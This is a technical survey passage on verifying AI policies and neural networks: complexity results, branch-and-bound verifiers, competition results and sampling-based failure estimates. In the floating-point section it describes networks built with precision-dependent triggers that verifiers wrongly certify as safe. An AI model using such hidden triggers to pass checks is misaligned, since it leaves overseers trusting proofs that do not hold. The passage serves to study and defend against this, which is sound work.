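The hardness holds for any discount factor, including $\tfrac12$. With that factor, the last translation implies that the competing first actions may have almost equal value. Their totals differ only through the final reward, and a reward after $2^{40}$ steps has a weight of $2^{-2^{40}}$, a decimal that starts with more than 300 billion zeros. The difference has no practical importance, but a verifier of exact optimality still has to determine which action is better.

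The difficulty disappears if a small error is acceptable and $\gamma$ is not too close to 1. Paul Tseng's *Solving H-Horizon Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log H* (1990) gives an approximation algorithm whose running time grows with $\log H$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 3,000 steps away is weighted by about $8\times10^{-14}$, so a horizon of a trillion steps is hardly different from one of 3,000. Tseng's similar result for the undiscounted case needs an extra assumption about the MDP's policies.

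For most practical purposes, the theorem is a reason to verify that a policy is near-optimal rather than exactly optimal. It is a serious obstacle only if the horizon is extremely long, the agent gives distant rewards nearly full weight, and the exact best action matters.

### Describing states by variables

More often, verification is hard because there are too many states to list. Planning researchers usually describe a state by true-or-false variables and specify how each action changes them. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) illustrates this with the task of building a sandcastle. Two variables record whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, which gives four states. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability ½ behind a moat and ¼ without one, and a failed attempt may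 destroy the moat.

A plan that always digs twice and then builds succeeds with probability 0.4375. A better plan checks for a moat after each attempt at digging and stops digging once there is one. With at most three attempts, it succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs only 1.75 times on average. A plan that may keep trying eventually succeeds with certainty.

With 60 variables instead of two, there are $2^{60}$ states. Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, proved that deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with sufficient probability is EXPTIME-complete if the plan may run for any number of steps. If it may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

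Exponential time is enough for the unlimited case because an algorithm can write out all the states and solve the resulting MDP by linear programming. For the short horizon, an algorithm can explore the tree of possible actions and outcomes one branch at a time. The tree may have exponentially many branches, but the algorithm only needs to store the current branch and a running total for each step along it.

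*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* studies agents that maximise their average reward per step. It reports that replacing a list of states with a short description generally raises a problem's complexity from polynomial to exponential time.

### Checking a policy and finding one

A policy for $2^{60}$ states can still have a short description, such as "dig until there is a moat, then build". Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a short plan that may loop forever is PSPACE-complete. Following the plan in the MDP is a random process with no choices left to make, so a program can compute the plan's chance of success using polynomial memory. Finding such a plan is also PSPACE-complete, since one can guess a short plan and then evaluate it. Littman and colleagues conclude that the unrestricted problem is EXPTIME-hard only because some tasks require plans too large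 to write down.

Verifying that a policy is optimal takes more than evaluating it, and the difficulty depends on whether the policy must be optimal in every state or only from the start state. The every-state version is in PSPACE, because a verifier can go through the states one by one, evaluating the policy and applying the one-change test in each, and reuse the same memory each time.

Littman's theorem implies that verifying optimality only from the start state is EXPTIME-complete. Any planning task can be given a new start state where the agent either begins the task or accepts a lottery that succeeds with probability 0.6. The policy "accept the lottery" is very short, and it is optimal exactly when no plan for the task succeeds with probability above 0.6. Deciding that is as hard as the original planning problem. The one-change test doesn't help because the policy may act badly in states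 it never visits, so its values there don't show what a better policy could achieve.

For short horizons, the obstacle is that the optimal policy may be too large. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) represents policies as circuits that take a state and output an action, and gives the horizon in unary. Evaluating such a policy is complete for the counting class PP. But some MDPs have no optimal policy with a polynomial-size circuit, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

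In the MDP that proves this, the environment randomly generates a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables, one literal at a time. The agent then declares the formula "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and the environment picks a random true-or-false assignment to the variables. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2 points. Declaring "satisfiable" earns $2^{n+1}$ points if the assignment satisfies the formula and 1 point if it doesn't. For ten variables and a single satisfying assignment, "satisfiable" earns 2,048 points with probability 1/1,024 and 1 point otherwise, or about 3 points on average. If there is no satisfying assignment, it always earns 1 point. The optimal policy must therefore recognise every satisfiable formula with $n$ variables, so a small circuit that computes the policy would also give a small circuit for 3-SAT.

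Such a policy can be described by a short program that tries every assignment and then declares the result, but this program takes exponential time to choose an action. Liberatore's theorem rules out descriptions that are both short and fast to use.

Verification can be easier if the developer supplies more than the policy. Liberatore also considers circuits for the value function, which gives the expected reward from each state at each number of remaining steps. If every action has a short list of possible outcomes, checking that such a circuit matches some policy is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a single state where the value equations fail is a short counterexample. It follows that checking whether the circuit gives the *optimal* values is also in coNP, since the Bellman equation is just as easy to check at one state.

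That puts the problem in the same class as proving that a ReLU network is safe on all inputs. The equations only need to hold approximately. If each is off by at most 0.001, the errors add up to at most 1 point over 1,000 steps. But the developer has to find a suitable value function first, and Liberatore gives evidence that some short policies have no suitable value function with a short description.

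### When the agent can't see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that only hint at the state. The disk assistant from the earlier examples can't see whether a user will need a file. Suppose users need 2% of files, and that they have opened half of those this week but only 5% of the others. If the assistant sees that someone opened a file this week, the probability that the user needs it rises to

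$$\frac{0.02\times0.5}{0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.05}\approx17\%.$$

A good policy has to account for everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps, and the best action may differ for each.

Littman and colleagues compare such problems with those in which the agent sees the state. Each problem is to decide whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. A unary horizon has polynomially many steps.

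| States given as | Horizon | Any policy, state visible | Any policy, state partly hidden | Policy of limited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Unary | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| List | Infinite | P-complete | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| Variables | Unary | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete |
| Variables | Infinite | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

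NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$ contains the problems that a program can solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. The last column applies whether or not the agent sees the state. In its first two rows, limiting the policy's size makes the problem *harder* when the agent sees the state, because the policy may have to take the same action in different states without losing much reward. In these cases, the limit makes no difference once it allows a policy as large as the list of states or actions.

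*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* extends the undecidability to a broad class of problems in which the horizon is infinite or indefinite and the agent has only probabilistic information about the state. The agent's beliefs are probabilities that can take infinitely many values, so a search can't rely on a belief recurring. Limiting the policy's size restores decidability, because the agent can then remember only a limited amount about its history.

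Discounting makes approximate answers possible for POMDPs by reducing the problem to a finite horizon, but the exact problem remains undecidable, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes. Even short horizons can be difficult in practice. The paper covers a harder setting, in which the agent doesn't know which of several POMDPs it is in, and the longest horizon that its faster algorithm solved was seven steps.

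### Safe policies and optimal policies

A proof of optimality shows only that a policy is best for the reward the developer specified. In the disk example, asking first is the best policy, with an average of 0.78 points, because deleting a file that the user needs carries a penalty of 100. If the penalty were below 11, deleting without asking would be optimal. With a penalty of 5, for example, it would earn $1-0.02\times5=0.9$, and a verifier would correctly certify it as optimal. Leaving every file alone is safe under all these rewards, but it earns nothing, so it is never optimal when asking is allowed.

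A safety property can be specified without a reward, using only a set of states that the system must never enter. Safety is also sometimes easier to check than optimality. For a system and policy with short descriptions, deciding whether any run enters a forbidden state is in PSPACE, whereas deciding whether the policy is optimal from the start state is EXPTIME-complete.

Recent work applies this idea to learned policies. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines a state as safe if some policy can avoid failure from there, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A *fault* is an action by the learned policy that may lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Suppose the assistant starts a clean-up script that it can't stop, and ten steps later the script deletes an unapproved file. The deletion is the failure,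 but the fault is starting the script, because after that no policy could guarantee safety.

In 2025, Jain and colleagues introduced a testing method that searches for runs of a learned policy that end in failure, then determines which states along each run were safe. This locates the faults, which helps developers repair the policy. The safety test resembles the Bellman equation, with a value of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones. An action's value is that of its worst possible outcome instead of the average over outcomes, and the best action has the lowest value.

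The original algorithm for this test, TarjanSafe, explores possible runs from the state in question. It is often fast because it can stop once it finds a safe policy that visits few states. But Schmalz and Jain constructed tasks with $2d+2$ states on which it must follow $2^d$ paths. For $d=30$, that is over a billion paths through 62 states. Another method works backwards from the forbidden states and marks a state as unsafe once every action there might lead to an unsafe state. Its running time is at most linear in the number of listed transitions, but Schmalz and Jain found it unusable in practice because there are too many unsafe states to mark.

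The paper's own algorithm, iPI, is a form of policy iteration. It starts from an existing policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes an action only where the proof fails. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, and it can stop early when a small safe policy exists. It performed about as well as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks, most of which suit TarjanSafe, and scaled exponentially better on a task based on the game Flappy Bird. All three algorithms need a model that lists every possible outcome of each action, so a policy they find safe may still fail if the real environment produces an outcome the model leaves out.

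## Running a complete verifier in practice

Complete verifiers often do much better on trained networks than the worst case suggests, especially if the network or the set of allowed inputs is small. Most use a procedure called branch and bound.

### The procedure

1. Write down the property. The user gives the verifier a network, the allowed inputs and the outputs that would count as a failure.
2. Bound every unit. The verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit's weighted sum over all allowed inputs. A unit whose sum is never negative is always on, and one whose sum is never positive is always off. All other units are undecided.
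3. Try to prove the property from the bounds. If the limits on the output exclude every failure, the proof is finished.
4. Otherwise, split on an undecided unit. The verifier creates one case in which the unit is on and another in which it is off, then returns to step 2 for each case.
5. Stop when every case has a proof, when one of them produces a counterexample, or when time runs out.

Many tools run a gradient attack first, since a counterexample makes the other steps unnecessary. Once a case has no undecided units, the network is linear in that case and a linear program gives the exact answer. The procedure therefore always finishes, given enough time.

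Suppose a verifier must prove that the network $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which computes the absolute value of $x$, outputs at most 1 for every $x$ between −1 and 1. Both units are undecided, because $x$ and $-x$ can each be positive or negative. Interval bounds put each unit's output between 0 and 1, so they show only that the total is at most 2, which doesn't prove the property.

The verifier now splits at $x=0$. If $x\ge0$, the first unit outputs $x$, which is at most 1, and the second outputs 0. If $x\le0$, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, which is also at most 1. Both cases give an upper bound of 1, so the property holds.

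### Better bounds

Interval bounds failed at first because they allow both units to output 1 at the same time, which no single $x$ can cause. Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. If an undecided unit's weighted sum $s$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then

$$\lambda s \;\le\; \max(0,s) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(s-l)$$

for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, the two upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to exactly 1, so linear bounds prove the property without any split.

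These lines form a relaxation, which replaces an exact condition with a looser one that is easier to compute with. *Bound propagation* carries such limits through the whole network. Interval methods work forwards from the inputs, while linear methods carry two linear functions back from the output to the inputs (*Verified SHAP*, 2026). The propagation methods in that paper become exact when the set of allowed inputs shrinks to a single point. A verifier can therefore split the range of an input instead of a unit, which works well for networks with few inputs.

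The choice of $\lambda$ matters for lower limits. Suppose we want to prove that the output in the example is never negative. Slopes of 1 for both units give the lower limit $x-x=0$, which is enough. Slopes of 1 and 0 give $x$, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the method α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to make the limits as tight as it can.

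### How the number of cases grows

Now suppose the network has $k$ inputs, each feeding its own copy of the two units, and adds up all the results. The property to verify is that the total is at most $k$. With interval bounds, each undecided pair adds 2 to the limit and each decided pair adds 1, so the verifier can't close a case until it splits every pair. It therefore needs $2^k$ cases, which is more than a million for $k=20$. Linear bounds still need no splits, because every pair contributes exactly 1.

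Linear bounds are also too loose for some networks. Soltanalian mentions networks that take one number between 0 and 1 for each node of a graph and add up $|x_i-x_j|$ over its edges. The largest output is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of nodes when we divide the graph in two. For a triangle this is 2, because two of the three nodes always end up in the same group. But linear bounds that treat each unit separately let every edge contribute 1, which gives a limit of 3. To prove the limit of 2, the verifier has to split the problem into six cases, one for each order of the three inputs. If a network adds up the results for 20 separate triangles, the same method needs $6^{20}$ cases, or about $3.7\times10^{15}$.

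A bound on several units together would avoid all this work, since the three differences in a triangle never add up to more than 2. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that bounds on single units have limited precision, while joint bounds for every unit take much longer to compute. Its method therefore computes joint bounds only for selected units, instead of splitting on them.

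Verifying a trained network usually takes far fewer than $2^k$ cases, for two reasons. When the set of allowed inputs is small, most units are decided at the start. The verifier also seldom has to split every remaining unit, because it can close a case as soon as the bounds rule out a failure, however many units are still undecided. Both advantages shrink as the input set grows, because more units become undecided and the lines fit the ReLUs less closely.

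### Three ways to organise the search

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over true-or-false choices with a solver for linear constraints. Reluplex (2017) worked this way, and NeuralSAT is a current example. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of on-or-off choices is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. In the triangle, for instance, $x_1>x_2$, $x_2>x_3$ and $x_3>x_1$ can't all be true. According to its developers, NeuralSAT also needs no tuning for each new problem.

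The second option is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, as for the cart controller. For an undecided unit with weighted sum $s$ and output $y$, the 0-or-1 variable $a$ appears in four constraints:

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge s,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le s-l\,(1-a).$$

Setting $a=1$ forces $y=s$, and $a=0$ forces $y=0$. The user can pass these constraints to a commercial solver such as Gurobi, which has well-developed methods for choosing splits and tightening bounds. This works well for small networks, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) warn in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

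The third option is branch and bound with fast bound propagation, which is the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN. It builds the condition for each split into the calculation of the bounds, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of cases at once. The bounds for each case are looser than those from a linear program, but the verifier can check so many more cases that it is usually faster overall.

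These approaches overlap. NeuralSAT also uses bound propagation, and α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming for some small networks.

### Results from the annual competition

Since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems, using rented computers of equal price. A query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout.

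*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The organisers noted that the best tools were converging on branch and bound with linear bounds on GPUs.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 queries, or 94%. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

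| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | about 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
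| Traffic signs, weights mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16 but only 123 of 200 for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel, and ReLUs are easier to bound than attention. The perfect score on the 3-SAT networks doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the formulas were random and had at most 100 variables.

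The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries without a recorded error. Two researchers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, runs a gradient attack, tries linear bounds and then stops. It solved 1,551 queries, or 46%, which suggests that nearly half of the competition's queries can be solved without splitting. SuperSimple proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties, because the team that supplied them had removed those that basic linear bounds could prove.

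One benchmark tests whether verifiers wrongly certify unsafe networks. Its designers trained networks with hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. SuperSimple found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45, although it also gave one answer that the organisers marked incorrect. This is direct evidence that systematic search can find failures that attacks miss, at least in networks built to hide them.

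The 94% is not an estimate of how likely α,β-CROWN is to succeed on a new network. Participants propose and vote on the benchmarks, many teams adjust their tools to each one, and proposers choose time limits that fit the competition. In addition, nearly a third of the queries come from the sentence classification benchmark, whose networks are tiny. Without that benchmark, the 94% falls to 91%.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than any other entrant, but this result also needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier, because they removed nearly all queries with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

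### Timeouts and memory

In a longer experiment, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran the strong verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Each run had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. Those timeouts alone took about five weeks of computing time.

The timeouts were unevenly distributed. For two CIFAR-10 classifiers and changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, where 1 is the full brightness range, Kaulen obtained these results:

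| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate, but the verifier proved less about it. The wider network may also be more robust because, given the timeouts, its true robustness could be anywhere between 60.3% and 74.6%.

Large networks also run into a memory limit, because standard tools keep all the weights and bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models across several GPUs. The first, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU part of every matrix calculation. On two GPUs, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for a network with one very wide hidden layer. But to avoid constant communication between GPUs, it uses interval bounds for some hidden units. On a six-layer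 network, this shifted the final bounds by as much as 792, which makes them useless for most properties.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Each GPU collects a layer's full matrix just before using it and then discards it. The bounds stay identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. With this method, Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier. They also found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during branch and bound, so dividing the weights doesn't solve the main problem.

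Tighter relaxations can help more than extra GPUs, because they reduce the number of cases the verifier has to check. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied changes of limited Euclidean length, so the allowed inputs form a ball around the original image. Interval methods enclose this ball in a box. With 3,072 inputs, the corners of the box are about 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, and the verifier has to account for all the inputs that are inside the box but outside the ball.

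An earlier method used ellipsoids instead, but only ones aligned with the coordinate axes. A layer's weights usually tilt and stretch the ball, so an aligned ellipsoid that contains the result can be much too wide. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and adjust the linear bounds to fit it. On five small image classifiers, they improved verified accuracy over the best earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% when they added branch and bound. These gains apply to networks trained without a limit on how strongly they amplify changes, on which the older ellipsoids work badly.

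### How far this is from frontier models

VGG16, with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the main part of the 2026 competition. The largest language models with public weights have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many. The architectures also differ widely. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. These transformers classify only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly.

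The size of the input regions is a larger obstacle than the number of parameters. Each transformer query allows every colour value to change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. That covers up to $3^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{1465}$, too many to test one by one. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of this size, and the proof covers only those that look almost exactly like one particular photograph. In another benchmark, some queries ask whether a classifier still recognises an object if a robot's camera moves by at most a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 queries, but the camera on a robot in use would move much further.

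Text doesn't have an obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. The sentence classification benchmark uses a language model to turn variations of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers, then defines a box that contains these lists. The verifier checks how a network with one hidden layer classifies points in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a sentence with the same meaning as the original could still fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces, so the 662 counterexamples don't necessarily all correspond to sentences that the network misclassifies.

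Agarwal and colleagues argue that verifying language models in practice will require sets of prompts with a compact description, such as all texts that match a given pattern. A verifier could then analyse the pattern instead of listing the prompts. No current tool comes close to proving that a frontier model meets a specification covering every prompt up to the length of its context window.

### Proofs that fail in the running program

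Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds after each operation. Suppose we add the term $5(1-s)$ to the absolute-value network, where the program computes $s$ as $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ from left to right. In exact arithmetic, $s=1$, so the extra term is 0 and the proof that the output never exceeds 1 still holds. Single-precision numbers have only 24 significant bits, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ changes nothing. The program therefore computes $s=0$, and its output is 5 too high for every input.

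Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences as triggers. The networks behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers when the program uses a particular precision or adds numbers in a particular order. All the verifiers they tested certified behaviour that the deployed networks did not have. Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the proof is still about a different function from the one the deployed program computes. Since the order of additions can vary between runs, a proof about the program has to cover every possible order. Fixed-point arithmetic might avoid this problem, since its rounding errors have known limits.

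Rounding also causes disagreements when nobody is trying to cheat. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers marked incorrect rose from 7 to 58 across the six tools other than SobolBox, which relies on sampling. A correct proof of the exact property can be marked incorrect if a near miss counts as a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, a near miss still earns points but no longer overturns another tool's proof. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier's code.

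An alternative is to verify the program itself with tools made for ordinary software, which follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can matter even for a single function. The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in single precision its output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

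Eight software verifiers were tested on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

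## Estimating failure rates by sampling

No tool can prove that a frontier model behaves well on every prompt, so developers mostly run the model many times and count the failures. This works for any system they can run, but it can only show, with some level of confidence, that the failure rate is below some limit under a stated distribution of inputs.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is at least $\varepsilon$, then

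$$(1-p)^n\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n},$$

and the right-hand side is at most $\delta$ whenever

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a tester runs a network on $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ independently sampled inputs, rounded up, and finds no failures, they can report with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure rate on that input distribution is below $\varepsilon$. For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/0.05)$ is about 3.0, so the tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ samples.

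| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 1 |

A billion uses a day is realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. By contrast, the weather-reporting agents' ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%.

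Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only increases the required runs from three million to 6.9 million. Ruling out a rate ten times lower always takes ten times as many runs. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million has to plan for 4.7 million runs.

A confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being safe. If a developer tests 20 bad versions and releases the first one that passes, the chance of releasing a bad version can be as high as 64%. For the same reason, a developer who repairs a failure needs fresh inputs for the next test.

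When failures are common, the tester usually wants to measure the rate rather than rule it out. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the measured share of failures $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge t\bigr)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

About 18,400 runs are therefore enough to measure any failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The bound requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare, because it also has to cover rates near one half, where the measured rate varies most between samples. Under this bound, measuring a rate to within one in a million would require 1.8 trillion runs.

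Neither formula contains the size of the network or the number of states. Both model a run as the toss of a coin whose bias is the only unknown. The disk assistant with $2^{60}$ states therefore needs exactly as many runs as the one with four. A larger system only increases the computation needed for each run.

### Counting the failing inputs

If the inputs come uniformly from a finite grid, the failure rate is the number of failing inputs divided by the number of grid points. An alternative to sampling is to count the failing inputs exactly. This problem is in #P, the class of problems that ask how many certificates an NP question has, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with access to such counts could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so exact counting is probably much harder than finding one failure.

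*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete. The proof builds on the flawed 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues, but it also works with Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network, because that network's failing inputs correspond one-to-one to the solutions of the formula the network encodes.

One exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether any input in a region fails and whether any passes. If none passes, the whole region is unsafe, and if none fails, the whole region is safe. If some fail and some pass, the method cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. On a small example network with a grid of 10,201 inputs, it finds 8,951 failures, or 87.7%.

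The number of regions soon becomes unmanageable, so Marzari and colleagues also developed an approximate method, CountingProVe:

1. Sample some failing inputs and cut the region at their median along one dimension, so that each part contains about half of the failures.
2. Toss a coin to decide which part to keep.
3. Repeat until the region is small enough for an exact count. After $s$ cuts, multiply the count by $2^s$ and divide it by $2^\beta$ for a small safety margin $\beta$.

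A failing input survives all the coin tosses with probability $2^{-s}$, so the average estimate is the true count divided by $2^\beta$, even if the cuts divide the failures unevenly. By Markov's inequality, each estimate is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The method keeps the smallest of $t$ estimates, which is too high only if all of them are, and this happens with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, this is $2^{-7}$, or less than 1%. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives a probable upper bound on the number of failures.

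For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took more than three hours, while CountingProVe took about 40 minutes and gave intervals about three percentage points wide. With five or ten inputs, the exact count didn't finish in 24 hours, and CountingProVe took two to five hours. For one aircraft collision avoidance network, CountingProVe placed the failure rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours.

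Plain sampling would have been much faster. By Hoeffding's bound, about 12,000 random inputs give an interval of the same width with 99% confidence, and a network this small can process them in under a second. Exact counting has an advantage when failures are very rare, because it finds them however small their region is. CountingProVe loses much of that advantage because it uses randomly sampled failures to place its cuts.

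The location of failures can matter as much as their number. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained thousands of agents on two navigation tasks and found that failing inputs may cluster in small regions that an ordinary test would probably miss. In *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), Marzari develops methods that map safe regions with probabilistic guarantees. A developer could use these maps to block the system's actions outside the safe regions.

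### Sampling whole runs

Statistical model checking, which Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced in 2002, applies sampling to systems that act over time. A simulator produces runs, a trace checker decides whether each one satisfies a temporal-logic formula, and a statistical test determines when to stop sampling.

A common choice is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which compares two hypotheses after every run. Suppose the disk assistant is acceptable if at most 0.1% of its runs break a rule and unacceptable if at least 0.2% do, and we allow about a 5% chance of error either way. The test keeps a score, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the results are at a 0.2% failure rate than at 0.1%. Each clean run lowers the score by about 0.0010, and each failure raises it by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The test accepts the assistant if the score falls to −2.94 and rejects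 it if the score rises to +2.94.

The test can stop early when the answer is clear. An assistant that never fails passes after 2,940 runs, and each failure adds about 690 runs to that number. Five failures in quick succession lead to rejection.

Either verdict is acceptable if the true failure rate lies between 0.1% and 0.2%. This gap makes the problem manageable. As the gap shrinks, the number of runs needed grows without bound, and for language models the problem with no gap is PP-complete.

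Statistical model checking avoids the state explosion problem because it never lists the states, but it applies in fewer cases than ordinary model checking. The specification has to be one that can be checked on a finite run, such as "every request gets an answer within 10 steps". The simulator also needs a probability for every choice. The probabilities of users' requests aren't known, so the tester has to pick a distribution, and the result holds only for that distribution.

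### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a guarantee against all small changes to an input, including those an attacker chooses. This is possible because the developer replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier runs the original on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value, and returns the most frequent answer.

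Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the exact guarantee in 2019. Suppose the original classifier gives answer A on a share $p_A>\tfrac12$ of all noisy copies of an input. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within the Euclidean distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

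To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance $r$, which moves all the noisy copies by the same amount. The share of copies with answer A falls the most if a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the region with answer A from the rest. In this worst case, the new share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r<R$.

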